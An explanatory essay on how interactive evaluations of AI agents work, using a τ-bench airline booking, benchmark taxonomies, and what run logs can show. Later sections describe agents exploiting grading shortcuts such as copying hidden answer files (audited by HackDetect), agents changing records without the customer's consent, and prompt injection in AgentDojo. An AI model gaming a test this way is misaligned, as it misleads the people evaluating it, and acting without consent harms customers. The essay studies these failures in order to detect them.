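# Interactive evaluation of AI agents: what evidence a test admits and what its scores can show

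## What makes an evaluation interactive

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which someone gives the system an input, records what it does, and applies a rule that turns the record into a score. A benchmark is a published collection of such tests with a common scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. For years, the usual test for language models, programs that produce text in reply to text, was a fixed question and a single answer from the model.

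Many of these models now work as agents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a system that plans and acts towards a goal in a complex environment with little human input. An agent may search the web, edit files, change records in a company's database or talk to a customer, and its early actions affect what it encounters later. An interactive evaluation is a test that lets the agent's actions have these effects and takes them into account when judging the agent.

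### A flight booking

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) puts a language model in the role of a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. The 50 airline tasks share a made-up database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can reach this database only through 13 tools, six of which change the data. The agent also receives a policy document with the airline's rules on baggage, payment, changes and refunds. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees.

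In the first airline task, the customer is Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy, with three bags and no insurance. She will not leave before 11 a.m. and prefers the cheapest suitable flight. She would like to pay with two travel certificates. If the airline accepts only one, she wants to use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card. The simulated customer is also instructed to reveal only what the agent asks about.

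Yao and colleagues show a successful run by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent asked for the user ID and trip details, looked up the profile and searched for direct flights. It found two, leaving at one and six in the morning. The customer mentioned the 11 o'clock limit only after the agent offered these. A second search returned four routes through Atlanta. Two left late enough, and the customer chose the cheaper one, at $255. She then asked to use both certificates. The policy allows one per reservation, so the agent proposed using the $250 certificate and charging $5 to the card, and booked the trip after she agreed.

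A program then scores the run as r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct end state that the benchmark's makers wrote in advance. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the customer needed, which the program checks by searching for particular strings. Mia Li's task lists no such strings, so only the database counts. The agent can fail through a small slip, such as entering the wrong number of bags to charge for, because the booking tool does not check that number against the rule that gold members in economy take three bags free.

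This kind of scoring works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, which explains the precise detail about certificates. Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, looked for places where the customer could reasonably have answered differently, and reworded the instruction until they found none.

### The parts of the test

The *model* in this run is GPT-4o. The *scaffold* is the software around it. Here it is a thin layer that supplies the policy as a standing instruction, describes the tools, and lets the model either write to the customer or call a tool at each turn. Many papers call the scaffold the harness, which can be confusing because "harness" also means the infrastructure that runs the whole test. Anthropic's developer guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the "agent harness" from the "evaluation harness" and points out that anyone who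 evaluates an agent is evaluating a model and a scaffold together.

The *protocol* is the set of conditions for the run. In τ-bench, it includes the starting database, the tools, a limit of 30 agent actions, and the rule that the conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. It also prevents the agent from reading the customer's instruction and the customer from seeing the agent's tool calls. The customer is the *counterpart*, the party the tested system interacts with.

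The *trajectory* is everything the agent observed, did and caused during the run, in order. The *log* is whatever part of it someone stored. An *artifact* is anything from the run that the evaluator accepts as evidence, such as a final answer, a changed database or the whole trajectory. The *scoring procedure* is the rule that turns artifacts into a judgment. The *grader* applies that rule, and may be a short program, a person or another language model. Anthropic's example of a flight booking shows why these distinctions are needed. The agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

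One run is weak evidence of reliability, since the simulated customer phrases things differently each time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every task at least three times for their main results and introduced pass^k, the chance that k separate runs of a task all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. With six successes in eight runs and k = 2, the estimate is 15/28, about 54%. The older measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, is 27/28, or 96%, on the same runs. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 there was below 25%.

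On the airline tasks, its single-attempt score was 35%. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the 50 airline tasks and added a telecom domain. In March 2026, *𝜏³-Bench*, from Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built the original, added document search and voice calls and corrected errors in the older tasks. According to Sierra, the best models now routinely score above 80% on the airline, shop and telecom tasks.

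### Evidence in, judgment out

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes any evaluation as a mapping, E: X → Y. X is the set of artifacts that the evaluator accepts as evidence. Y is the set of possible judgments, such as a score, a ranking, a pass or fail, or a written diagnosis. E, which the paper calls the evaluation program, is the procedure that turns the evidence into a judgment.

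For a multiple-choice question, X contains a letter and E compares it with the answer key. For Mia Li's booking, Y contains only 0 and 1, and E is the product r. X contains the final database and the agent's messages to the customer, but not the rest of the trajectory, so searching for flights ten times instead of once would not change the score.

Suppose that one agent lists the flights and the price, waits for the customer to confirm, and then books. Another makes the same booking without asking, which the policy forbids. Both leave the database in the same state, so both score 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful run. To catch the second agent, an evaluator would have to include the order of messages and tool calls in X and add a rule to E that checks for a confirmation before every change to the data.

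Xuan and colleagues generalise this, arguing that in an interactive evaluation X grows from a final response to a trajectory, which includes observations, tool calls, changes of state, replies from counterparts, costs and the final result. E must then specify which properties of the trajectory count. These could include completion, wasted steps, broken rules, recovery from mistakes and treatment of the customer. E may also have to combine several graders and average over runs with different outcomes. The judgment applies to the whole system, including the scaffold, because all of it produced the trajectory.

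### When a single answer is enough

Xuan and colleagues call the older kind of test response-centered evaluation and credit it with solving real problems. Every model receives the same questions, so the scores are comparable. Anyone can rerun the test, and the total of right answers is easy to read. The format also suited the tasks of the time, such as translation, summarisation and question answering, where the input contains most of what a judge needs to know and no answer affects the next question.

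Interaction makes a test more expensive and harder to repeat exactly. In 2024, one conversation in τ-bench's shop domain cost about 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer. Nearly all of the agent's cost was for input, mainly the long policy and tool descriptions. The customer's wording varies from run to run, so a fair comparison needs several runs of each task. Xuan and colleagues take seriously the concern that expensive tests favour large laboratories.

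Their criterion for choosing a test is the claim the evaluator wants to make. If a fixed input and a final output contain the relevant evidence, a single-answer test is the better design. Someone who wants to know whether a model can read the airline's baggage table can paste in the table, ask how many free bags a gold member gets in economy, and check that the answer is three. A simulated customer would add only noise and expense. But this question doesn't test whether the model will look up the membership level unprompted during a booking and enter the right number.

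The cost argument has limits, however. Xuan and colleagues note that many tests that look like single-answer tests already generate code, test logs or edited files before the answer, then discard them. Keeping and scoring that material may cost little.

### Consequential interaction and what it leaves out

Xuan and colleagues define interactive evaluation in terms of consequential interaction. A setting has consequential interaction when the system operates in a loop with something outside itself (tools, an environment, users or other agents), what it encounters next depends at least partly on what it did before, and that dependence matters for the evaluation. An evaluation is interactive when the evidence it admits includes trajectories from such a setting and its scoring procedure turns them into judgments about the system.

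Mia Li's booking meets all three. The customer mentioned the 11 o'clock limit because the agent showed two early flights. An agent that booked the $100 direct flight without asking would not have learned of the limit and would have failed.

Experimental evidence also suggests that the third condition can affect scores considerably. In the telecom domain of τ²-bench, the customer has tools as well, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. Barres and colleagues also ran a version with no customer, in which the agent controlled every tool itself, and its success rate was around 20 percentage points higher. Guiding the customer evidently added difficulty beyond working out the repair.

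Several kinds of test resemble interactive evaluation but fall outside the definition. The first is the scripted dialogue. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each to test whether models keep obeying an instruction such as avoiding all pronouns. It isn't interactive because the user's side of every conversation was written before any model took part, so the thirtieth question is the same whatever the model said in reply to the twenty-ninth. The test still found that, with a single instruction to follow, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. *One Battle After Another* (2025), a paper on the same kind of instruction-following, says that static conversations allow controlled comparison but miss the way a model's earlier replies steer a dialogue.

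SEQUOR is still a slightly awkward case. The model's earlier replies remain in the conversation it reads, so a bad answer at turn 5 could worsen its answer at turn 40. The test falls outside the definition because earlier turns can affect later ones in this way only through the model's own text.

Tool calls do not make an evaluation interactive if they only perform hidden computation and change neither the evidence nor the state of the environment. τ-bench includes a calculator among its tools, but an arithmetic test that offered the same calculator and marked only the final number would still be a single-answer test. A flight search counts as interaction even though it changes nothing in the database, because its results determine which flights the agent offers and therefore what the customer says next.

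The third exclusion is reasoning with no external loop. A model may write pages of working, criticise its own draft and revise it without anything outside the model responding. Yao and colleagues gave their agents a "think" function, which looks like an action in the log but does not affect the database or the customer. It did not improve the scores. Xuan and colleagues allow that such reasoning can be valuable evidence where a protocol exposes it, but deny that it is interaction by itself.

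A live benchmark changes over time but is not interactive. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley et al., 2024) aims to stop models from scoring well on questions they had already seen in training. It draws questions from recent mathematics competitions, news articles, research abstracts and datasets, replaces about a sixth of them at each update, and holds new ones back from publication for a month. A program checks each final answer against a known correct one. The maintainers change the questions, and nothing a model does during the test affects the next question.

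### Whether this is only a new name

According to Xuan and colleagues, interactive evaluation differs from other tests in that earlier actions shape later evidence and the scoring procedure uses the resulting trajectory. They raise the objection that the term may just relabel existing trends toward dynamic, live, executable and holistic tests, and reply that those terms address other problems. Fresh questions deal with leaked answers, running a program makes its correctness easier to verify, and a broad suite covers more abilities. A test can have all of these features and still consist of fixed inputs and final outputs.

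The reply is convincing for live benchmarks, as LiveBench shows, but less clear-cut for executable ones. Xuan and colleagues say that a benchmark stays response-centered if it runs code only to check a final submission, yet they count τ-bench as interactive even though its grader mostly checks the final state of a database. One can defend the difference on the grounds that a submitted program is an answer the system chose to hand in, while the database holds the accumulated effects of what the agent did, including effects it never reported. But a repository that an agent has edited and tested over many steps could fit either description, and the definition sets no minimum for how much of a trajectory a grader must use for the evaluation to count as interactive.

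It is more useful to ask which claims a benchmark's score can support than to sort benchmarks into interactive and non-interactive. In τ-bench, the final state of the database is good evidence that an agent leaves the right booking, but the score cannot support the claim that the agent asks before it acts. Both claims concern the same 50 conversations, so readers cannot tell from the label "interactive" which one the score supports. Xuan and colleagues classify evaluations along two axes, the evidence admitted and the scoring procedure.

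## Classifying evaluations by evidence and by scoring procedure

Xuan and colleagues derive their two axes from the mapping E: X → Y. One axis sorts evaluations by the kind of interaction that generates the evidence in X, and the other by which aspect of that evidence E scores. Each axis has four categories, so the grid has sixteen cells. A benchmark may occupy several cells, since many report more than one kind of score. Neither axis sorts by subject matter, so a test on shopping websites and a test on an operating system can share a cell.

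### The categories

The first category on the evidence axis is *tools and environments*, where the system works on web pages, phones, apps, operating systems or games, and a click or a file edit changes what it can see next. In the *users* category, a real or simulated person gives instructions that may be incomplete or may change, and the evidence includes how the system clarifies them. *Other agents* covers negotiation, competition, delegation and teamwork, where messages, role assignments and joint plans may count as evidence. *Hybrid and dynamic systems* combine several of these categories, often with memory or an environment that changes over time, so a mistake in one session can cause problems in a later one.

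On the scoring axis, *task success* measures whether the final state meets the goal. *Process quality and efficiency* covers tool choice, number of actions, clarity of communication and, for code, how far the edits spread. *Recoverability and robustness* covers whether a system detects its mistakes, revises its plan, resists misleading guidance and keeps working when conditions change. *Safety, alignment and social competence* covers cooperation, honesty about uncertainty and avoidance of unsafe or manipulative strategies.

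An evaluator could score an agent's attempt to book Mia Li's flight in four ways. Task success depends on whether the right reservation exists at the end. A process score could be based on the number of searches the agent needed. To test recovery, an evaluator could make the booking tool fail once and watch what the agent does next. A safety score could be lowered if the agent charges her card before she agrees.

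### Seven benchmarks in the grid

WebArena tests agents on tasks on working websites. Xuan and colleagues use it as an example both of tools and environments and of task success. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), which audited 15 agent benchmarks, describes WebArena similarly, saying that its tasks require many decisions but the main reported result is whether the agent succeeded.

SWE-bench belongs in the same cell. It gives an agent a code repository and a description of a fault, and a program checks whether the agent's patch fixes it. As Mazaheri and Mazaheri note, the result does not show whether the agent asked about an ambiguous description or stopped after a minimal fix. Xuan and colleagues would like coding benchmarks in the other columns too. Two agents may receive the same pass mark on the hidden tests even though one diagnosed the fault and made a small edit while the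 other wrote a brittle patch fitted to the tests it could see.

τ-bench goes in the users row because of its simulated customer, and under task success because its reward depends on the result. ToolSandbox also simulates a user, but it scores milestones during the run as well, and Xuan and colleagues cite it for process quality.

SOTOPIA puts language agents into social situations with one another, so it falls under both "other agents" and "safety, alignment and social competence". Xuan and colleagues think benchmarks of this kind still tend to reduce an encounter to overall success or a judge's preference. An agent could therefore score well even if it exploited a partner's concessions.

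AgentDojo spans two columns. It has 97 tasks and 629 cases of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The benchmark reports how often the agent completes its real task, which is a task-success score, and how often the attack succeeds. Xuan and colleagues cite the benchmark for robustness.

Xuan and colleagues' leading example for hybrid systems is MemoryArena, which tests an agent's memory over several sessions of interdependent tasks. Most tests in this row score task success or process quality. GAIA2 is an exception, since they cite it for both persistent state and robustness.

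| Evidence from | Task success | Process quality and efficiency | Recoverability and robustness | Safety, alignment and social competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and environments | WebArena, SWE-bench, AgentDojo | | AgentDojo | |
| Users | τ-bench | ToolSandbox | | |
| Other agents | | | | SOTOPIA |
| Hybrid and dynamic systems | | | GAIA2 | |

These are only examples, so an empty cell here does not mean that nobody has built a benchmark for it.

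### Three patterns

Xuan and colleagues map a larger set of benchmarks and find that most fall under task success, while few test recoverability and robustness. They see a mismatch, because many benchmarks let an agent produce a long trajectory and then score only how it ended. *OpenClawBench* (2026) similarly describes scoring in WebArena, τ-bench and the computer-use test OSWorld as still centred on outcomes or actions, without directly measuring whether the agent used intermediate evidence reliably.

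The second pattern is that tests in different settings tend to measure different things. Tests with tools and environments usually measure task success or process and efficiency, while tests with other agents more often measure safety and social competence. Xuan and colleagues suspect that designers measure what comes naturally in each setting. They would prefer designers to start from a claim, such as that an agent stays safe while using tools over a long period, and then build the setting and scoring to support it.

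Mazaheri and Mazaheri report less coverage of efficiency. They scored each of their 15 benchmarks 0, 1 or 2 on six qualities, and none earned a 2 for efficiency, because it appeared only as a timeout, a cost figure or a secondary analysis. The two papers may use different thresholds for counting efficiency as covered. OSWorld-Human, one of the 15, has a stricter efficiency metric and still did not earn a 2. Mazaheri and Mazaheri call the scores their own audit judgments, which nobody has independently replicated.

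Hybrid systems have the least coverage, especially for recovery and safety. Xuan and colleagues consider this the most worrying gap because tests of hybrid systems would most resemble real deployment. An agent that keeps its memory and file access for weeks can build on an early error long after a single-session test would have ended.

### How Xuan and colleagues sampled the literature

Xuan and colleagues picked the benchmarks in the grid by hand, favouring those with academic influence, open-source adoption or a role in evaluating leading models, and they say the set is not a census. Their list of representative benchmarks has 22 entries under interactive evaluation. With so few benchmarks spread over sixteen cells, some cells would have few entries however many benchmarks the field had produced. The preference for influential work also makes hybrid systems less likely to be included, since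 many hybrid benchmarks date from 2026 and have had little time to gather citations.

A second, larger sample supports dividing the field into three stages rather than sixteen cells: response-centered evaluation, task-driven extensions and interactive evaluation. Task-driven extensions add tools, code execution or web access but are still organised around a fixed outcome.

To build this sample, Xuan and colleagues collected papers that cite their representative benchmarks and kept those with words such as "bench", "arena" or "gym" in the title. They added searches of Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, for each year from 2020 to 2026. After removing duplicates, they kept a paper if it had appeared at a top venue, had at least 50 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or had a citation velocity of at least 1.5. They define this as

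citation velocity = citations / max(months since publication, 3).

The three-month minimum stops a brand-new paper from qualifying on one or two citations. A two-month-old paper with five citations passes because its citations are divided by three, which gives about 1.67.

Xuan and colleagues then used a language-model classifier to assign each paper to a stage, or mark it irrelevant, based on its title and abstract. They ran it on the full sample only after it matched more than 90% of the labels they had assigned by hand. It labelled ambiguous papers "interactive" only if they explicitly emphasised trajectories, changing state or feedback.

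A comparison of 360 academic papers from 2024 to 2026 with 43 benchmark families in the latest public reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team found that task-driven and interactive tests were more prominent in the company reports. The mix of stages differed significantly between the two groups (χ²(2) = 7.09, p = 0.029). If the two groups had the same mix, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

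The association is weak, however. With 403 items, the statistic corresponds to a Cramér's V of about 0.13, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The statistic is also only slightly above the usual significance threshold of 5.99, so a modest number of misclassified items could change whether the result is significant. A classifier that reads only abstracts will miss some details of scoring, and the hand-labelled set consisted of well-known benchmarks, which may be easier to classify than the rest.

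A bigger problem is that the company reports were the most recent ones, while the academic papers covered more than two years in which interactive tests were becoming more common. Publication dates may therefore explain part of the difference. Companies also choose which results to publish, so their reports may not reflect what they test internally. Xuan and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive and do not conclude that academics are behind. They suggest that academic benchmarks put more weight on comparability and repeatability, while companies need evidence about long interactions. The sample makes it plausible that the two groups publish different mixes of tests, but it cannot confirm the three patterns in the grid because the classifier did not sort papers into the grid's cells.

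### Where the categories blur

The four categories on the evidence axis describe whom or what the system interacts with, not what the evaluator accepts as evidence, so the axis does not quite match the definition of X. τ-bench and ToolSandbox share a row because both simulate a user, although only ToolSandbox scores milestones along the way. τ-bench and WebArena are in different rows even though both mostly judge the final result.

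The meaning of "admit" affects the finding about task success. Xuan and colleagues say that many benchmarks admit trajectories as evidence but score only the outcome. That description is fair if admitting evidence means storing it. But if it means passing the evidence to the scoring procedure, as the formula E: X → Y suggests, those benchmarks do not admit trajectories. An axis that listed what the grader receives (a final answer, a final state, selected steps or the whole trajectory) would directly show the gap between what a benchmark stores and what it scores.

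It is also unclear which tests belong in the hybrid row. τ-bench has a user, tools and a database that changes during the run, and its telecom successor gives the user tools as well. Both could fit the description of hybrid systems as combinations of tools, users, agents, memory and changing environments. However, Xuan and colleagues seem to have persistence across sessions in mind, which would exclude them. The looser reading would add noticeably more tests to the row, so the finding that hybrid tests are rare depends partly on this choice.

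BrowseComp is also hard to classify. It asks agents to find obscure facts on the web and mainly checks a short final answer. Xuan and colleagues name it and the web-navigation test Mind2Web as examples of interactive evidence, but their list of benchmarks puts both under task-driven extensions, together with SWE-bench. One can argue for either label, because searching the web is interactive but the scoring ignores how the agent searched. However, the paper's count of interactive benchmarks depends on which label it uses.

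The scoring axis has a similar problem, because it sorts tests by the quality they judge and leaves out how they judge it. A program that inspects a database and a language model that reads a transcript can both judge task success, but they make different errors. *AlphaEval* (2026) instead sorts more than 90 agent-related benchmarks by method, such as comparison with a reference, formal verification or judgment by a language model. Most of these benchmarks use a single method per task, whereas evaluation in production usually needs several.

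The safety column is especially broad. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 safety benchmarks on six axes of their own, including where the adversarial pressure comes from, how realistic the environment is, and whether a test measures safety together with usefulness. They list AgentDojo as a safety benchmark, while Xuan and colleagues cite it under robustness.

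Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so they found no evidence that the benchmarks rank models alike. Some disagreement is to be expected because the four tests cover three different kinds of risk, but a model's position on one test in the safety column is still a poor guide to its position on another.

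The classification also has no axis for the claims that benchmarks support, only for the evidence they admit and their scoring. Xuan and colleagues open their paper by saying that benchmarks differ in all three, but they expect the claim to follow from a good match between evidence and scoring. Yet WebArena and SWE-bench share a cell, even though success at WebArena supports a claim about using websites and success at SWE-bench supports one about repairing code. The cell also doesn't show whether either result extends to websites or repositories outside the test.

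### Starting from the claim

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts evidence-centered design, a framework from educational testing that starts with the claim. The designer first states which systems the benchmark is for, who will use the results and how they should interpret them. In five modules, the designer then defines the capability, creates test items that should reveal it, decides how to prompt or prepare each system, selects the items to use, and specifies how to turn responses into a score. The designer must describe each choice, justify it and support it with evidence.

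Liu and colleagues applied this to BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, three benchmarks for language models. They found little information about intended users and little evidence that the tests measured what their makers wanted to measure. HELM, for example, reused BoolQ's yes-or-no questions to measure social bias, among other things, without showing that the questions suited that purpose.

This makes up for the missing claims axis, but it does not replace the grid. It produces a worksheet of 20 questions about one benchmark, so using it to compare fifty would be slow. All three case studies were also single-answer tests. The scaffold fits into the step about preparing each system, but none of the modules deals specifically with a customer whose next reply depends on what the agent has just done.

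### Whose judgment counts

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) presents an older scheme that classifies measurements of people working with language models, partly by who does the judging. Three two-way distinctions give eight categories. A measurement concerns either the process or the output, comes from either the user or a third party, and assesses either quality, such as accuracy, or preference, such as enjoyment.

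According to Lee and colleagues, conventional tests occupy only one of these cells, in which a third party judges the quality of the output. τ-bench belongs in the same cell because a program does the judging, not the customer. A test that produces its evidence through interaction can therefore still score it in the conventional way. The grid of Xuan and colleagues has no place for a user's opinion of the experience, although an evaluator could include it in X.

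Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 interactions on five tasks, including solving crosswords, summarising text and inventing metaphors. They used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and one model from AI21 Labs. A model that did worst in conventional tests sometimes did as well as the others, or better, when people worked with it. The models are out of date, so their rankings have little value now, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that scores well in one of the eight cells will score well in the others.

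### Decisions and long-lived state

Other schemes divide behaviour that the grid treats as a single column. Mazaheri and Mazaheri distinguish six decisions an agent may need to make: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover. An agent that books Mia Li's flight without her agreement fails at "confirm", even if the booking is correct. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also record the kind of mistake separately from its consequence, because entering a wrong argument may be harmless in one run and leak private data in another.

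They had eight models apply these labels to 1,342 synthetic items. The models' agreement with the correct labels could change substantially when the prompt no longer listed the options. Claude Opus 4.7 generated all the items, and no human checked a sample, so the exercise illustrates a measurement risk and does not rank the models.

Shen (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Running Agentic Workflows*, concentrates on agents that work for days or weeks. The question is whether an agent's beliefs, commitments and goals stay sound over that time. Shen proposes five things to measure:

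- how quickly the agent revises a belief after the facts change
- whether it can resume after an interruption without repeating finished actions
- how well it replans when a new constraint arrives
- whether it notices a gradual shift in what the user wants
- whether one agent passes its knowledge, progress and goal to another intact

For the first of these, an evaluator would change a fact during the run, perhaps by updating a document the agent can read, and count the steps until the agent acts on the new information. Shen suggests runs of at least 40 steps with several such changes. An error that leads to an outside commitment would weigh three times as much as one confined to the agent's reasoning. τ-bench includes none of this, since its tests last a single session and nothing changes without the agent's knowledge.

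The proposal gives the hybrid row needed content, but it is a self-published concept paper with no benchmark or results. In its opening example, an agent renewing a contract takes 47 reasonable steps but saves only 4% when its instructions required 10%. A grader that marks each step separately would miss this, but one that compared the signed contract with the instructions would catch it, so the example is weaker than it looks. Shen's case is stronger for failures that may not show in the final result, such as when an agent correctly guesses that the user's priorities have changed instead of asking.

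### Target, evidence and evaluator

The classification that best fits the question of what a score can support comes from a survey of AI systems that build things such as software, videos and slide decks. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artifact Creation*, reviewed 230 systems and 29 benchmarks. They use "artifact" more narrowly, for the finished product. They separate three matters that the two-axis grid runs together:

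- The *target* is what the evaluation is about: the product, the trajectory that led to it, or the system as a whole.
- The *evidence channel* is what the evaluator observes. The six channels are reference material, structured data, rendered output, runtime behaviour, the history of construction, and results in use.
- The *evaluator* is what turns the observation into a judgment: a fixed rule, a specialised model, a general language model or a person.

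Wang and colleagues then specify which claims each target supports. A success rate averaged over many tasks supports a claim about capability at those tasks, but not about reliability or robustness. Showing reliability requires repeated runs under the same conditions, and showing robustness requires deliberately changing the conditions. By this distinction, τ-bench's pass^k measures reliability, which is not named in the two-axis grid.

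Wang and colleagues coded 18 evaluation protocols in this way. SWE-bench, for example, evaluates only the product, applying fixed rules to reference material, program structure and the behaviour of the running code. All 18 evaluate the product, but only five explicitly evaluate the trajectory, and another five do so in a limited way. Three go beyond task capability and test a property of the system. One of these tests reliability, and the other two test how well the system responds to changed goals or intervention. These counts agree with the finding that outcomes dominate, although Wang and colleagues chose three protocols for each of six kinds of product and warn against reading the totals as frequencies.

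Unlike the grid of Xuan and colleagues, the scheme of Wang and colleagues has no category for whether the system worked alone, with a customer or against a rival. Wang and colleagues' survey also excludes agents that answer questions or use tools without building anything. For a test like τ-bench, a reader would want the counterpart from the grid and the target, evidence channel and evaluator from the scheme. The evidence channel is usually the hardest of these to establish from a published score, because it depends on what someone stored during the run.

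## What the record of a run contains and what each part can show

The log of a run may contain everything from the first instruction to the grader's verdict, or little more than a score. Kirgis and colleagues divide its possible contents into inputs, execution and outputs, and point out that an evaluator needs different parts to answer different questions. An evaluator looking for signs of ability in a failed run may need only the execution. To decide whether an agent cheated, the evaluator also needs the instructions, because one task may allow an action that another forbids.

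### From the first instruction to the verdict

The inputs are everything in place before the agent acts. For Mia Li's booking, they include the airline's policy, the descriptions of the 13 tools, the scaffold's settings and the starting database. The benchmark, the scaffold and the company that provides the model may each add instructions, so it can be hard to reconstruct what the agent received. These instructions can also conflict. Kirgis and colleagues mention an evaluation in which the benchmark's prompt contained an instruction to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged returning as much context as possible. Someone who had only the benchmark's prompt might mistake the agent's answer for disobedience.

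At each step of a run, the model produces an output, which often starts with written reasoning and usually includes a tool call. The tool returns a result or an error, the environment may change, and the model takes its next step. A full log of Mia Li's run would contain both flight searches and their results, the messages in between, and the booking call with all its details, including the number of bags to charge for.

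The record needs separate entries for changes of state, because a tool does not always do what its name suggests. Kirgis and colleagues found that the airline benchmark's cabin-upgrade tool changed only the price. A list of tool calls would therefore show an upgrade that the database did not contain.

The outputs are the agent's submission, the reason the run stopped, and the grading. An agent may stop because it considers the task finished or because it has used up its 30 actions. Wang and colleagues warn against treating a stop at a fixed limit as a sign that the agent completed the work by itself. Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing the grader's input, its rubric (the written criteria it applied) and its decision, because the grader can cause a wrong score. If the log of a failed booking contains only a 0, a reader can't tell whether the reservation was missing, the number of bags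 was wrong or the grader malfunctioned.

### What happened, what the log holds and what the grader scored

The scored evidence can be thought of as a portion of the log, but the log is not always just a portion of the trajectory, because it can also contain things the agent never did.

τ-bench's grader works out the correct end state by carrying out the benchmark's own list of correct actions. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined stored runs from HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and found the grader's actions mixed into the list of the agent's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. Suppose that an agent refused to book Mia Li's flight. Its stored list of actions could still include a perfect booking. The score of 0 might be right, but anyone who used the list to count the agent's steps or study its mistakes would be misled.

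A stored score can be ambiguous too, since a recorded failure may mean that the agent was never graded. In an interactive test, the grader usually runs once the agent or the simulated user ends the conversation in the expected way. If a scaffold ends it differently, the grader may never run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* notes that benchmarks usually store a missing grade as a failure.

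### Records and claims in the airline example

In a hypothetical version of Mia Li's run, the agent changes the passenger details on another of her reservations without asking, which the policy forbids. It then notices the mistake, restores the old details and books the right flight. The benchmark's makers have also left the correct end state in a file that the agent can open. Copying the booking from that file would be a shortcut, a way to earn the score without using the capability the test is supposed to measure.

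| Record | Task done | Rule broken, then undone | Error noticed | Shortcut taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final message | Shows only that the agent reported a booking | Only if the agent admits it | Only if the agent mentions it | Only if the agent admits it |
| Final database | Yes, if the reference end state is correct | No, because the restored details look untouched | No | No, because the booking looks the same either way |
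| Action log (tool calls and their results) | Usually, if the results are accurate | Shows both changes, but not whether the customer agreed to them | Suggests it, but the customer may have asked for the reversal | Shows that the agent opened the file, but not whether it was allowed to |
| Full trajectory | Yes, when read with the goal | Yes, when read with the policy | Often, from the order of events and messages | Often, when read with the rules on what the agent may use |
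| Grader's record | Shows why the run passed and whether the grader followed its rule | Only if the grader checked for it | Only if the grader checked for it | Shows whether the copied booking earned credit |

The final database is strong evidence that the task was done but almost useless for the other three claims. The action log is much better evidence for those, but it lacks the conversation. The conversation matters, for example, in a rubric that Kirgis and colleagues wrote for a different question, whether a customer had talked the agent into breaking the airline's policy. The rubric counts a case only if the policy forbids the request, the customer pushes for it, and the agent then grants it. An agent that wrongly cancels a booking before the customer applies any pressure has made an ordinary error. A cancellation made under pressure could leave the same change in the database and the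 same call in the action log, so only the order of messages and calls distinguishes the two cases.

### The audit bundle

To show that a shortcut inflated a score, an auditor has to combine several of these records. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, specify a bundle of five:

- The *specification* states what the task asks for, which resources the agent may use, what should stay hidden and how the grader scores the result.
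- The *trajectory* holds the messages, tool calls, searches, and files read and written.
- The *submission* is the answer, patch or file that went to the grader.
- The *score record* identifies the task and gives the metric, its value and the grader's output.
- The *comparison score*, which is optional, is the score on the same task without the shortcut.

Their audit procedure, HackDetect, uses a language model to assess, from selected evidence in the bundle, whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. The procedure attributes a misleading score to an agent's shortcut only if all three answers are yes. The score stands if the agent reads a hidden file but nothing from it reaches the submission, or if the agent copies hidden answers but gets no credit for them. A score can also be misleading without a shortcut, for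 instance when a faulty grader gives full marks to an empty submission.

One HackDetect case concerns a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The task named a publicly documented best solution with 60 comparisons, the agent submitted that design, and the grader gave it full marks. HackDetect classified the score as misleading, partly because the trajectory contained no independent search for a solution. That inference requires a complete log, since an unrecorded search would look the same as no search.

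The comparison score is what allows an auditor to measure the damage. Shao and colleagues define the inflation as

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where the first term is the score with the shortcut and the second is the score without it. In a test they constructed, an agent had to work out from data which variables cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. Using this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, so G was 0.621. Without the lower figure, an auditor could show that the order had helped but not by how much.

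### What a missing part rules out

Each part of the bundle is needed for a particular conclusion. A reviewer needs the submission to tell whether a hidden file influenced the agent's work, and the score record to tell whether that influence raised the score.

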